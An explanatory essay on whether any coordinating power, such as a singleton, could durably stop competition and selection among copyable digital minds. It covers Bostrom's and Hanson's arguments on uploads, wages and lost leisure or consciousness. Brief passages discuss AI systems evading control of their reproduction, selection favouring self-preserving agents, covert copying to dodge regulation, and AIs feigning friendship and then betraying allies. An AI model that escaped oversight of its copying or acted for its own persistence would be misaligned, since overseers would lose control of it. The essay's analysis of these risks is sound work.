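# Can Any Coordinating Power Permanently Stop the Evolution of Digital Minds?

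## What is the dispute about, and what do its terms mean?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It might be a copy of a particular human brain or an AI system built from scratch. Since the 1990s, a few writers in economics and philosophy have asked what would happen to a population of such minds if they could copy themselves freely. Copying is a kind of reproduction, and fast reproduction gives natural selection more chances to act. Selection might then gradually eliminate anything that uses more resources than it brings in, including things people value for their own sake, such as leisure and perhaps consciousness. The dispute is over whether any power could permanently restrain that process, and whether it would have to be a single power with authority over everyone.

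Suppose two groups of digital minds start out equal in numbers and wealth. Members of the first spend part of their time on music, friendship and rest. Members of the second work without a break and spend everything they earn on making more copies of themselves. If the first group doubles every twelve months and the second every ten, the second will be about a thousand times larger after fifty years. With doubling times of twelve and ten days, the same gap opens in 600 days. Both groups would run short of hardware well before then and start to compete for the same resources. The dispute is about whether anyone can stop the second group from taking over, and for how long.

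In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) distinguishes two meanings of "taking over". The second group might get the first group's resources, so that the first dies out. Or the first group might survive indefinitely, even in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom counts both as disasters. Survival with a shrinking share is the milder one, but it still diverts resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who only wants a few minds of the first kind to survive will find this outcome much easier to accept.

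### What copying changes

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out the economics of one kind of digital mind, the upload, which he later called an "em". Making an upload would require a good enough model of how small brain units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) respond to one another, and a scan that records every unit, its state and its connections. Running the result on a computer should reproduce the person's outward behaviour, even if nobody understands how the brain works as a whole. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine without understanding the program. He says only that an upload must act as if it had feelings, which doesn't settle whether it would have them. He assumed that human-level AI would be harder to build than uploads. Later authors mostly drop that assumption, because the argument requires only that the minds be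 easy to copy.

A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. A copy of an adult upload needs no childhood or training. In Hanson's example, a copy of a contract lawyer is already a contract lawyer when it is made. Population growth then depends on how fast factories can make hardware, who will pay for it, and who will try to stop them. Bostrom thinks the number of uploads could double in days or less. He notes that even a civilization expanding into space at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to a power of elapsed time, while unchecked copying grows exponentially, so the population would eventually strain its resources. Hanson's argument about wages starts from this pressure on resources.

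Copying also lets people carry out selection deliberately. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky imagines a digital person who makes hundreds of copies to try different ways of learning a skill, keeps the most successful one and then copies it many times. The copies might run thousands or millions of times faster than a human brain, so each round could be very short.

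### How selection could act on software

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differential reproduction. Individuals must differ, their offspring must resemble them, and some must leave more offspring because of their differences. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AI agents meet these conditions. They differ in their algorithms, data and computing resources; developers adapt new versions from old ones; and agents that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves tend to replace the rest.

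Variation is the least certain of the three. A language model that copies its own weight file (the numbers that fix its behaviour) produces an exact duplicate, and Hintze (2026) observes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a lineage of exact duplicates cannot evolve. Selection favours faithful copying, since most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and a language model could reduce its error rate to zero, which no organism can do. Bostrom made a similar point earlier about uploads. A simple check could confirm that each copy matches the original before anyone runs it.

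But minds can come to differ without random copying errors. Uploads would learn, adopt new ideas, enhance some of their abilities and perhaps exchange mental modules, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could foresee all the results. The founding population would also vary from the start, because people do, and selection can act on that variation even if nothing new ever appears. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) sets out a classical result from the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher: without mutation, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. If the leisured group doubles in each round while the hard-working group triples, starting from equal numbers, mean growth is 2.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the mean should rise by 0.1. After one round the leisured are 40 per cent of the population and the mean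 is 2.6. This continues until practically everyone belongs to the faster group. Perfect copying would therefore prevent new kinds of mind from arising by accident, but it would not stop faster-growing kinds from displacing slower ones.

Inheritance is easy for software. Hanson expects uploads to pass their values to their copies far more reliably than parents pass theirs to children. A copy also keeps what the original has learned, which genes do not transmit.

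Differential reproduction depends on who decides which minds get copied. Among free uploads, it would depend mostly on money, since those who earn more can pay for more hardware. People decide which of today's AI systems get copied. In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal *PNAS*. Its central distinction is between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the paper overstates how near ecosystem scenarios are, though Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that he shares their view of how dangerous uncontrolled evolution would be. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators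 have no agreed way to measure when a system has crossed from a breeder scenario to an ecosystem one.

Software also differs from organisms in that a mind could design its successor. In Harris's model, each program designs its descendants, which may have little in common with it, while humans decide how much computing power the descendants get. Average fitness need not rise, because the model allows a line of programs that each design something worse. Harris proves that fitness climbs to the highest reachable level if it has an upper bound and if every program has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. Some faithful copying therefore helps selection keep its gains, although copying alone would stop evolution. The model leaves out communication among AIs and any adjustment of their designs to what others do, both of which would matter a great deal in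 a real economy.

### Fitness, and the two kinds of agent

A fitness function is the relation between an agent's traits and how fast agents of its kind multiply or gain resources. Harris uses the term more narrowly, for the computing power that humans allot to a program's descendants. In the wider debate, the function also depends on nature, markets and law, and its dependence on law makes control conceivable. If a government taxed the hard-working group heavily enough and gave the proceeds to the leisured group, the leisured group might grow faster, even if no one's character changed. Bostrom says that how a society is arranged partly defines which types are fit.

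Bostrom calls an agent *eudaemonic* if it keeps consciousness and activities that are worth doing for their own sake, even where these make it less efficient. A conscious machine that writes poems because it likes poems would qualify, so the term is not limited to humans or biological life. A *fitness-maximizing* agent has whatever traits spread fastest in its environment, regardless of their other value. In his scenarios, such agents may hand over most of their mental functions to outside services, or work without pause.

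The two labels can apply to the same agent. People today are not fitness-maximizers, since hardly any man donates to sperm banks as often as he can, but many human pleasures presumably helped our ancestors to reproduce. If a future society's rules rewarded play, playful minds would spread. The dispute is about environments in which the two labels apply to different agents. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who asked in a July 2025 talk whether goodness can compete, compares consciousness in such an environment to a vacation, which a sufficiently intense employer would take away. He also lists leisure, beauty, concern for the weak and adequate reflection on what is good among the things at risk.

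### What a singleton is

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says its powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and the ability to effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart. In his paper on evolution, Bostrom adds a stable alliance of leading powers and a moral code that enforces itself. If the code's followers can recognize one another and treat each other better than they treat outsiders, outsiders may find it in their interest to join, until everybody has. Even a world in which all advanced cultures had come to share the same basic values would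 count.

A world government in the ordinary sense is only one possible type of singleton, and a government of Earth alone would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton could be a tyranny, or it could contain a great variety of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does, and enforce only a few background rules that its inhabitants hardly notice.

This breadth affects what it means to say that "only a singleton could do it". If a thousand independent states agreed to protect leisure and enforced the agreement well for a million years, Bostrom could fairly call that arrangement a singleton, so it would not be a counterexample. The definition also settles part of the question of durability in advance, because an authority that a rival could overthrow lacks the first of the two powers. The definition leaves open whether anything can meet it, and whether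 valued traits could last in a world without a singleton. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* makes finer distinctions. It lists world government, strong multilateral coordination and strong defensive advantage (where holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it) as separate ways to escape competitive pressure. The last of these would not need a singleton.

### Halting, steering and protecting

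Stopping the evolution of digital minds could mean halting all evolutionary change, so that no new kinds of mind arise or spread. Bostrom rejects this option because preventing every unwanted variant might require a completely static society, with no experiments, enhancement or social reorganization, which he calls "fossilized". Halting change would also come too late, since some living people would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they had the chance.

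Under steering, the authority lets digital minds keep evolving but uses taxes, subsidies or selective bans to reshape the fitness function so that minds with valued traits do well.

Protecting a niche is a more modest aim, since valued traits need to be rewarded only in some part of the economy while the rest develops freely. Bostrom recommends a mixture of steering and protection. He wants eudaemonic agents to hold as many resources as possible in absolute terms, or at least never to have none. He does not want to eliminate minds that lack valued traits, since many of them would be harmless or useful. Robots that own property and feel nothing might even increase the total stock of resources.

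These aims require different amounts of control, which the word "control" can obscure. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the *PNAS* paper, calls for central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". It argues that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This is a serious problem for a ban on copying, but less of one for protecting a niche, because some evasion elsewhere does no harm as long as the niche itself stays protected.

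Each aim also needs a time span. "Durably" might mean for a few centuries or for as long as there are resources to govern. An order with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a millennium, and less than a one-in-20,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years. To be permanent, an order needs its yearly risk to keep falling, fast enough that the risks do not add up to near-certain failure. Bostrom proposes something close to this for a singleton that settles space. Its safety standards would tighten as technology improves, so that the probability of defection approaches zero. Calendar years may also be the wrong unit. One of Hanson's imagined uploads lives about 260 times faster than a human, so its views could change over some 26,000 years of experience in one century.

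### The two positions and their history

Bostrom argues that if competition would by default eliminate eudaemonic agents, only a singleton could prevent it, because any lesser power that protected traits with a competitive disadvantage would lose ground to rivals that did not. He says there is no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition would have this effect, and he warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

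Hanson expects copying to make the evolution of values a powerful force again. He argues that without a world government or strong multilateral agreements, a ban on uploads would only delay them, and that covert copying might continue even under a world government. He would rather accept uploads, or at worst tax them, since total wealth should rise. In his blog post *Earth a status report*, he also accepts that, in the long run, his descendants will go on competing and evolution will change them, "including as needed their values".

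The two men have worked from much of the same material. Hanson published his essay on uploads in 1994 and *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a model of a race to colonize space, in 1998. Bostrom circulated a draft of his evolution paper in May 2001 and published it in 2004. It cites both of Hanson's pieces, and Bostrom thanks him for comments. Bostrom's note on singletons followed, and he returned to the subject in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2016 Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting a society of uploads.

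Assadi's 2023 paper gave the worry a more neutral name, "evolutionary future", meaning a future that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen, whether good or bad. Carlsmith's talk two years later separated two problems that earlier writing had tended to treat as one. The first is an arms race, which better ways of making binding agreements might solve, because every party would prefer a truce. The second is agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible, which he calls "locust-like". Such agreements wouldn't help against them, because they don't want the race to end.

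## Would competition remove consciousness, leisure and other costly traits?

Bostrom describes two ways competition might eliminate what people value in minds, though he doesn't claim that either will happen. He is arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, that we can trust evolution to keep producing more complex and more conscious creatures because it has done so until now. He thinks this record is weaker evidence than it looks. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, observers would still find themselves on one of the remaining planets, with a long history of progress behind them. And even if that progress was nearly inevitable, it happened among creatures that could not copy themselves or swap parts of their minds, whereas his two scenarios concern what might happen once minds can do both.

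### Outsourcing the mind

In the first scenario, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to isolate single abilities within an uploaded mind and connect them to abilities from other minds. These abilities, or modules, might need training before they could work together. Modules that followed a common standard would combine more easily with others and so be more productive, which would push the economy towards standardization. If several standards survived, some modules might only translate between them.

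An upload in this economy no longer needs to know arithmetic, because it can buy time on an arithmetic module whenever it does its accounts. It can also hire a language module to put its thoughts into words and, eventually, an executive module that scans its goals and manages its life and assets better than it could itself. Some uploads would rather keep these abilities, but they would get less done with the same resources, and the uploads that outsourced more would gradually outcompete them.

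Bostrom worries that neither the modules nor the networks they form would be conscious. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society without any conscious beings. Nobody thinks a neurosurgeon harms a piece of brain by removing it to help the rest work better, so a single module may not matter morally. He compares the networks to corporations and states, which are very complex and contain many minds, but which most people assume have no experiences beyond those of their members.

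The comparison with corporations is doubtful. People in a corporation exchange a few words a second at most, whereas Bostrom imagines modules that send high-bandwidth signals between parts of different brains. Such a network is at least as much like a brain, which is also made of specialized parts, as it is like a company. It becomes less safe to assume that the network isn't conscious as its modules work together better.

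The scenario also assumes that minds work more efficiently in pieces, which Bostrom admits may be false. A mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both might have to fit a particular executive module, in which case the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. He refers to the economics of the firm, especially Ronald Coase's 1937 article *The Nature of the Firm*, which explains that firms do some work themselves because finding a supplier, agreeing terms and checking the result all cost something. Similarly, hiring a language module would be worthwhile for an upload only if the saving exceeded the cost of conveying to the module what the upload wants to express. Bostrom argues that human minds may be the best arrangement only for slow neurons that can't be copied or rewired at will. Without those limits, the best arrangement might be smaller,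 larger or very different.

### Conscious minds that only work

In the second scenario, workers would still be conscious, but their lives would lack most of what makes a life good. People enjoy humour, love, games, art, sport and conversation for their own sake. These pleasures helped our ancestors, but Bostrom asks why we should think they will continue to help. The fittest way of life might be constant, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

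An employer today has a reason to allow rest, because tired people work badly. That reason is weaker for uploads. An employer could save a copy of a worker who has just come back from holiday and start every shift from that copy. The worker would always feel rested, and nobody would have to pay for a second holiday. (The worker would also forget each shift, so this would suit some jobs better than others.)

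The workers would not necessarily be unhappy. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, warns against projecting our own feelings onto an emulated worker. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their loved ones again, but that is little evidence of how a mind shaped by selection for such a life would feel. He gives somewhat more weight to how people today feel while they work. Software minds might also have adjustable moods, in which case competition would favour the most productive mood. A life of constant work would be less horrible if the worker were cheerful, but it would still contain no friendship or music.

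### Why today's leisure is weak evidence

Bostrom argues that art and leisure could still disappear, even though they have survived a long history of competition and are now more widespread than ever. Human beings are out of evolutionary equilibrium, he says, because our desires evolved in other conditions. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and welfare programmes would keep alive any children they couldn't support. If technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve a direct desire for offspring or a dislike of birth control. Cultural change might raise birth rates sooner. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, grew rapidly because the average Hutterite woman had nine children.

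Our present comfort depends on the same disequilibrium. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. The economy has done so for the last two centuries because people want few children and those children take years to grow up. Copying digital minds could remove both limits. Today's leisure may therefore reflect a temporary gap between what people can produce and what they devote to reproduction. If so, its survival so far doesn't show that it gives a competitive advantage.

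Disequilibrium can't explain all such behaviour, though. Our Pleistocene ancestors also did things with no obvious use, when their desires presumably fitted their surroundings much better. A common explanation is that such behaviour works as a signal. Only a healthy peacock can maintain an extravagant tail, so the tail is a sign of health that is hard to fake, and peahens have evolved to prefer it. Dancing, joking and poetry may likewise show health, intelligence or spare resources. If advanced minds still need to impress one another, art and play may survive for that reason.

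Bostrom can't rule out that flamboyant displays would survive competition, but he doubts it. Many such displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. Uploads may also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already trust bank statements more than designer suits, and in future an auditing firm might inspect a mind directly and certify what it found. Any displays that did survive might have no value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by publicly destroying great quantities of wealth, and gang violence can also be a display.

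The auditing argument depends on how well anyone can inspect a mind. Early uploads would be copies of brains that nobody fully understands, so an auditor who looked inside one might not find out whether it was loyal or inventive. But an employer could run a copy of the applicant through a month's trial, and would learn more from that than from most displays. Uploads might still use humor to impress employers, but they would gain less by it.

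### How fast a small disadvantage acts

Suppose a lineage with valued traits has a growth rate *c* lower than its rivals'. After a time *t*, its size relative to theirs is multiplied by e^(−*ct*), whatever the overall growth rate. For the lineage to go from 99 per cent of the population to 1 per cent, this ratio must fall from 99:1 to 1:99, a factor of 9,801. That takes ln(9,801)/*c*, or about 9.19/*c*. If *c* is one percentage point a year, the decline takes about 920 years. Most of the early decline would be easy to miss. The lineage would still make up 91 per cent of the population after 230 years, but only half after 460.

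Faster economic growth shortens the time. An economy that doubles every month has a continuous growth rate of about 8.3 a year (12 times the natural logarithm of 2). If the valued traits reduce growth by 1 per cent of that rate, *c* is about 0.083 and the same fall takes about 110 years.

No population could double every month for 110 years. That would be more than 1,300 doublings, and about 266 would turn one mind into 10^80, the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Over those 266 doublings, a cost of 1 per cent of the growth rate would reduce the lineage's share only from 99 per cent to 94 per cent, while a cost of 5 per cent would reduce it to 1 per cent. Small disadvantages therefore have most of their effect after growth has ended, when minds compete to replace one another on a fixed stock of hardware. The formula still applies then, with *c* as the difference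 in replacement rates, but selection would stop if no mind ever lost hardware to another.

Bostrom's two senses of "outcompeted", extinction and a shrinking share, fit these two periods. During growth, a lineage's share can shrink while its numbers rise. A lineage that grew at 2 per cent a year while its rivals grew at 3 per cent would be nearly 100 million times larger after 920 years, provided there was room, but would have fallen to 1 per cent of the total. Once growth ends, a falling share means falling numbers and eventually extinction, unless something protects what remains. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could permanently prevent much stronger rivals from seizing their property. Strictly enforced property rights would let them keep what they already owned, but faster-growing agents would reach most unclaimed territory first.

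The time a mind spends on leisure is a poor guide to *c*. Suppose an upload earns 100, pays 90 for hardware and energy, and spends the remaining 10 on making copies. If it rests 5 per cent of the time, and rest uses as much computing power as work, it earns 95 and has 5 left, enough for only half as many copies. If it earned 1,000 with the same expenses, the same amount of rest would reduce its surplus from 910 to 860, or by about 5.5 per cent. Selection against leisure is therefore much stronger when wages are close to running costs, and Hanson expects upload wages to fall.

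All of this assumes that *c* is positive. If consciousness or friendship made a lineage grow faster, the same formula would describe how quickly those traits spread.

### Does consciousness cost anything?

Carlsmith's comparison of consciousness to a vacation assumes that an unconscious worker could do the same job with fewer resources, which he treats as an open question. Any agent that can introspect and has a basic model of itself and the world might be conscious. A civilization that cared only about growth would still need very capable agents to build its spaceships and solve new problems, so it might contain a great deal of consciousness. He is less hopeful about pleasure. Kindness might survive where it brings the benefits of cooperation, but that does little for the weak, who have nothing to offer in return.

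Even if self-modelling is enough for consciousness, outsourcing could make conscious minds rare. An economy might keep self-models in a few executive modules and use modules without them for all other work. Some consciousness would remain, but much less than if whole human-like minds did the same work.

If consciousness is just what certain computations are like from the inside, it uses no energy beyond what those computations use, and nobody could save money by removing it alone. Competition could still replace those computations with cheaper ones that give the same output. Whether consciousness lasts in the economy would then depend on whether the cheapest way to do a job happens to be a conscious one, and that may differ between accountancy and running a company.

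Early uploads would have some protection, because nobody can easily redesign a brain they don't understand. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems to remain broadly human psychologically. He argued in his 1994 essay that selection would favour uploads who value life even when it is hard or short, which is a recognizably human attitude.

This is compatible with Bostrom's first scenario if the two describe different periods. Outsourcing begins only when researchers can isolate a module from one mind and connect it to a module from another. By then, uploads might have existed for a long time, at least in subjective time. The all-work scenario could start much earlier. People differ in how much they want to rest, so selection could produce a population of tireless but otherwise ordinary human minds before anybody understood how brains work. An AI system designed from scratch need not start with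 a human psychology.

### Could competition favour friendship and curiosity?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, that harsh competition need not destroy values and may even create them. His first example is plankton. A great many species coexist, even though they compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere, where a single best species might be expected to displace the rest. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for the rest, which encourages specialization, and each new species creates openings for others. When one species becomes very common, selection also favours any rival that can counter it.

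Biologists call this last effect frequency-dependent selection, and the arithmetic above ignores it by treating *c* as constant. If rare types do better than common ones, *c* shrinks as the lineage with valued traits dwindles. It may even change sign, so that the lineage settles at a stable share instead of disappearing. The plankton example shows that competition can preserve variety, but not that the variety would include anything conscious. Millidge grants that plankton presumably have no values.

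Most of Millidge's case rests on cooperation. A group whose members help one another can beat individuals who fight among themselves, and he thinks affection and friendship evolved for this reason. Anger and envy help to punish those who exploit the group, while play and curiosity lead animals to explore. Other mammals have versions of all these drives, which suggests to him that a society of AIs might develop something similar. AIs could even cooperate better than people, because they could exchange internal states directly, remember one another's conduct for longer and read one another's code to check for deception.

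Millidge's argument requires agents that have roughly equal power, deal with each other repeatedly and have something to gain from trade. They must also have limited computing power, because Millidge regards values as shortcuts. A person who simply doesn't steal doesn't have to work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. An AI with enough computing power could do that calculation every time, so it might cooperate almost always without having anything a moral philosopher would call a value.

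In the discussion below the transcript, one commenter distinguishes caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from acting like a friend because it is useful, which limits how much the argument can prove. Useful habits are fragile. For example, a child learns to ask its parents for a lift, then stops when it grows up and no longer needs them. An AI that understood why friendship or curiosity was useful could reproduce the behaviour as a strategy without having the drive, and it would turn on its allies as soon as that was more useful. The commenter wants real friendship to survive into the distant future and doesn't much care about the imitation.

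Other commenters doubt that cooperation among AIs would be worth anything in itself. One points out that corporations also have reputations and keep agreements, and that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another thinks that evolution could have produced tool-using social omnivores whose instincts were as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Human cooperation also developed among creatures of similar power, and humans' treatment of other animals is a less encouraging precedent for how minds much stronger than ours would behave.

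A reply in defence of the talk concedes that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, but argues that this depends on the circumstances, and that future cooperation need not include humans or match what we think of as good. This is close to Bostrom's agnosticism. Millidge also expects cooperating minds to merge into larger ones. The parts of these larger minds, much like Bostrom's modules, would specialize far more than people do now, as liver cells can because other cells do everything else.

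A better argument for real friendship than the one from shortcuts is that it could make an agent a better partner. If minds can inspect each other's motives, they will more often choose an agent that would never betray an ally over one that is always recalculating whether to stay loyal. Sincere loyalty would then be an advantage even among agents with unlimited computing power. But an agent with a fixed rule against betrayal would pass the same inspection, and it could follow that rule without feeling anything for its allies.

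These arguments are weaker for leisure and art than for friendship and curiosity. Even the argument that curiosity helps minds explore supports only as much curiosity as the work requires. It gives no reason to expect that a mind would survive if it studied ancient pottery just because it liked it.

### What would decide the premise

Whether outsourcing would eliminate consciousness depends on whether single modules, or the networks they form, can be conscious, and current theories disagree about this. According to global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of information when it broadcasts that information to many specialized processors at once. A well-connected network of hired modules might do this, and then the outsourced economy could be full of conscious minds with unfamiliar boundaries. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical causal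 structure, and the theory's leading proponents conclude that conventional digital computers have almost no consciousness, whatever software they run. On that view, uploads would not be conscious, so consciousness would already be lost in uploading, before any outsourcing.

The answer also depends on whether whole minds or collections of parts do the same work more cheaply, which engineers can begin to measure. A commenter on Millidge's talk notes that the leading language models are general-purpose, and guesses that one large model outperforms many small specialized ones for the same training cost. The commenter also suggests training specialists to work together from the start, which might reverse the result. A lasting advantage for specialists would make Bostrom's first scenario more plausible, and one for generalists would make it less so, though neither would show which systems were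 conscious.

Testing whether competition would remove leisure, friendship and play would require comparing minds that have these motives with minds that only do whatever is useful. The comparison would have to cover the kinds of work that a future economy rewards, which nobody can yet list. It would also have to be very precise, because a disadvantage of 1 per cent is enough to remove a trait if minds keep replacing one another for long enough, and a trial accurate to within 5 per cent would miss a disadvantage that small.

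## Why does Hanson expect competition among copyable minds to be hard to suppress?

If governments could easily hold competition back, it would matter less whether competition removes leisure or friendship. Hanson doubts that they could, mostly because of the economics of deciding whether to make another copy of a mind.

### The decision to make a copy

In his 1994 essay, Hanson considers an upload who practises contract law and doesn't care whether more minds like hers exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That depends on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any starting money, would cover some minimum standard of living.

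If wages are far enough above the minimum, a copy can borrow the price of its brain and body and still be glad to exist while it repays the loan. A willing mind that lacks money can therefore still copy itself, as long as some lender expects the copy to earn. An original may want the company of copies or dislike the extra competition for work. Those feelings lower or raise the income at which she agrees to be copied, but some income is still enough.

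Suppose a million human contract lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and one lawyer can copy herself. A copy needs $10,000 a year for energy and payments on its hardware loan, and she thinks life is worth living on another $2,000, so she will make a copy if it can earn at least $12,000. Her first copy would earn $88,000 more than that. The copy has her values, so it would make the same choice about copying itself. If she and every copy each make one more copy per round, there will be 1,048,576 of them after 20 rounds.

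By then the wage has started to fall. If clients still spend $100 billion a year on contract law and every human stays in the trade, about 2.05 million lawyers each get about $49,000. This is still four times the copies' threshold, so they go on copying. They stop during the twenty-third doubling, when there are 8.3 million of them and each earns $12,000. The humans have left because they can't live on that. The trade now has eight times as many lawyers as before, all copies of one person.

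The final wage hardly depends on how many lawyers refuse to take part. If a thousand were willing instead of one, the trade would reach the same wage about ten doublings sooner. If a second lawyer of equal ability would accept $11,000, her copies would keep multiplying after the first lawyer's had stopped, and the wage would fall to $11,000. Hanson concludes that the wage in each trade falls towards the lowest that any capable upload will accept. Even if most uploads dislike such wages, they can't prevent them unless they can stop the minority who accept them.

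Hanson lists several obstacles that would delay this but not prevent it. Early uploads would lack good bodies. A large family of copies would think too much alike for some creative trades, though a standardized workforce might build a reputation more easily. People also learn most jobs by working beside someone who already knows the work. But even if no upload were trained in a trade, uploads would borrow to learn it if the wage covered their minimum and the cost of learning.

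The threshold can also fall. Hanson distinguishes a values limit, where almost no capable upload thinks another copy worth making at the going wage, from a subsistence limit, where uploads can't cover their living costs on anything less. With today's values, wages would reach the values limit first, since few productive people would work for bare subsistence. But copying multiplies the people with the lowest thresholds, and lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay. The $2,000 in the example would therefore shrink. Hanson doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, though, because a lineage that copied itself wildly out of a liking for copies would eventually lose out to one that spent money on training, or even on rest, whenever that was more profitable.

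### The later version

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly four times the cost of hardware and utilities once engineers have scanned only about 1,000 people whose ems compete for jobs, and have found about 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. With hardware at $10,000 a year, four times the cost would be $40,000, so this forecast allows a milder outcome than the example.

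In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson split the wage for each type of job into three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training an em divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. Copying makes the training part tiny, since training that costs $1 million adds only $1 to the cost of each of a million copies.

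In the later version, Hanson also forecasts economic growth. Because copies need no childhood, factories could make workers as fast as they make other capital, and the whole economy could grow at that speed. Hanson estimates that it would double every few weeks. He bases this partly on how long factories take to produce their own mass in machines and partly on past growth, which was faster in farming economies than in foraging ones and faster still in industrial economies. He works with a doubling time of one month and expects the em era to last a year or two. An em running at a thousand times human speed, which he considers typical, would experience that as one or two thousand years.

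### Why restriction is hard

Suppose one country limits copying and keeps lawyers' wages at $100,000, while its neighbour sets no limit and wages there fall to $12,000. Lawyers can draft contracts remotely, so clients in the first country would send their work to the second. The first country could ban imported legal work, but its firms would then pay about eight times as much as their foreign competitors for every contract.

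In the io9 interview, Hanson accepted that minimum wage laws could raise ems' pay, but thought they would disadvantage the places that passed them. If most places were slow and cautious about the first ems, the em economy would grow in the few that weren't, and "Such places would soon dominate the world." He expects the rules that spread to be ones that help a place compete, such as intellectual property rules that encourage innovation.

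How soon permissive places would dominate depends on how much faster they grow. Suppose a permissive country starts with 1 per cent of world output. If its economy doubles every month while the others barely grow, it matches the rest of the world in less than seven months. If it grows only three percentage points a year faster than the others, it needs about 150 years. Seven months is probably too short for governments to agree on a treaty about copying, though 150 years could plausibly be enough.

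A restrictive country would also have to deal with evasion within its borders. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) discusses how far law could hold wages up. Hanson asked James Hughes, a bioethicist who had criticized the 1994 essay, to imagine that an upload's hardware costs $1 a year and that the law sets its wage at $100. An upload called John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1 million a year, while secretly making 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000, plus the expense of hiding the computers. The copies are unlikely to complain, since they are all John.

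John's temptation to cheat grows with the gap between the legal wage and the hardware cost. At a legal wage of $100, he saves $990,000 by cheating. At $2, he saves $10,000, which might not pay for the hiding place. Hanson thinks that to stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an upload efficiently, or know how many workers each product requires. Governments would also have to prevent "free wage zones" everywhere, which he and Hughes agreed would take global governance. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising upload wages to more than ten times their unregulated level, but he gave no calculation for that limit. Hughes replied that better technology should make surveillance and enforcement cheaper.

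Fast minds would leave human regulators little time. An em running at a thousand times human speed lives through about 83 years in a calendar month. If the economy doubled every month, it would become nearly 17 million times larger in the two years a human legislature might take to pass a law. Speed would be much less of a problem for a government staffed by ems, because its regulators could run fast too. Hanson expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among ems, partly because leaders could run faster than other ems.

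### What Hanson concedes, and what he recommends

Hanson leaves open the possibility that copying could be stopped. In his 1994 essay, he says willing uploads would keep making copies "if not forcibly prevented", and that the main limits on reproduction would become "economic and political". In *The Age of Em*, he grants that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent the fall in wages, but says it would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. He told Hughes that he had assumed little regulation because economists usually analyse the simplest case first and then vary it, and that this wasn't a recommendation.

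Hanson told Hughes that a government would have to prevent the vast majority of possible uploads from existing to keep upload wages far above the cost of hardware. To avoid selection as well, it would have to severely limit the number of copies of each person. In the lawyer example, $100 billion supports a million lawyers at $100,000 each or 8.3 million at $12,000. A law that holds the wage at $100,000 therefore prevents about 7.3 million lawyers from existing, whether it caps their numbers or only sets their pay. Hughes accepted that some rules would reduce the incentive to make copies, but he thought this would be acceptable because he believed only existing people have rights.

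Hanson prefers accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, but this preference depends on who gets the extra wealth. People who owned shares in the new economy could gain more than they lost in wages, and a tax on uploads and copies could compensate the rest. Hanson notes in a footnote that this tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy counts as one person. He opposes segregation because violence is more common between separated groups than between groups that live and trade together.

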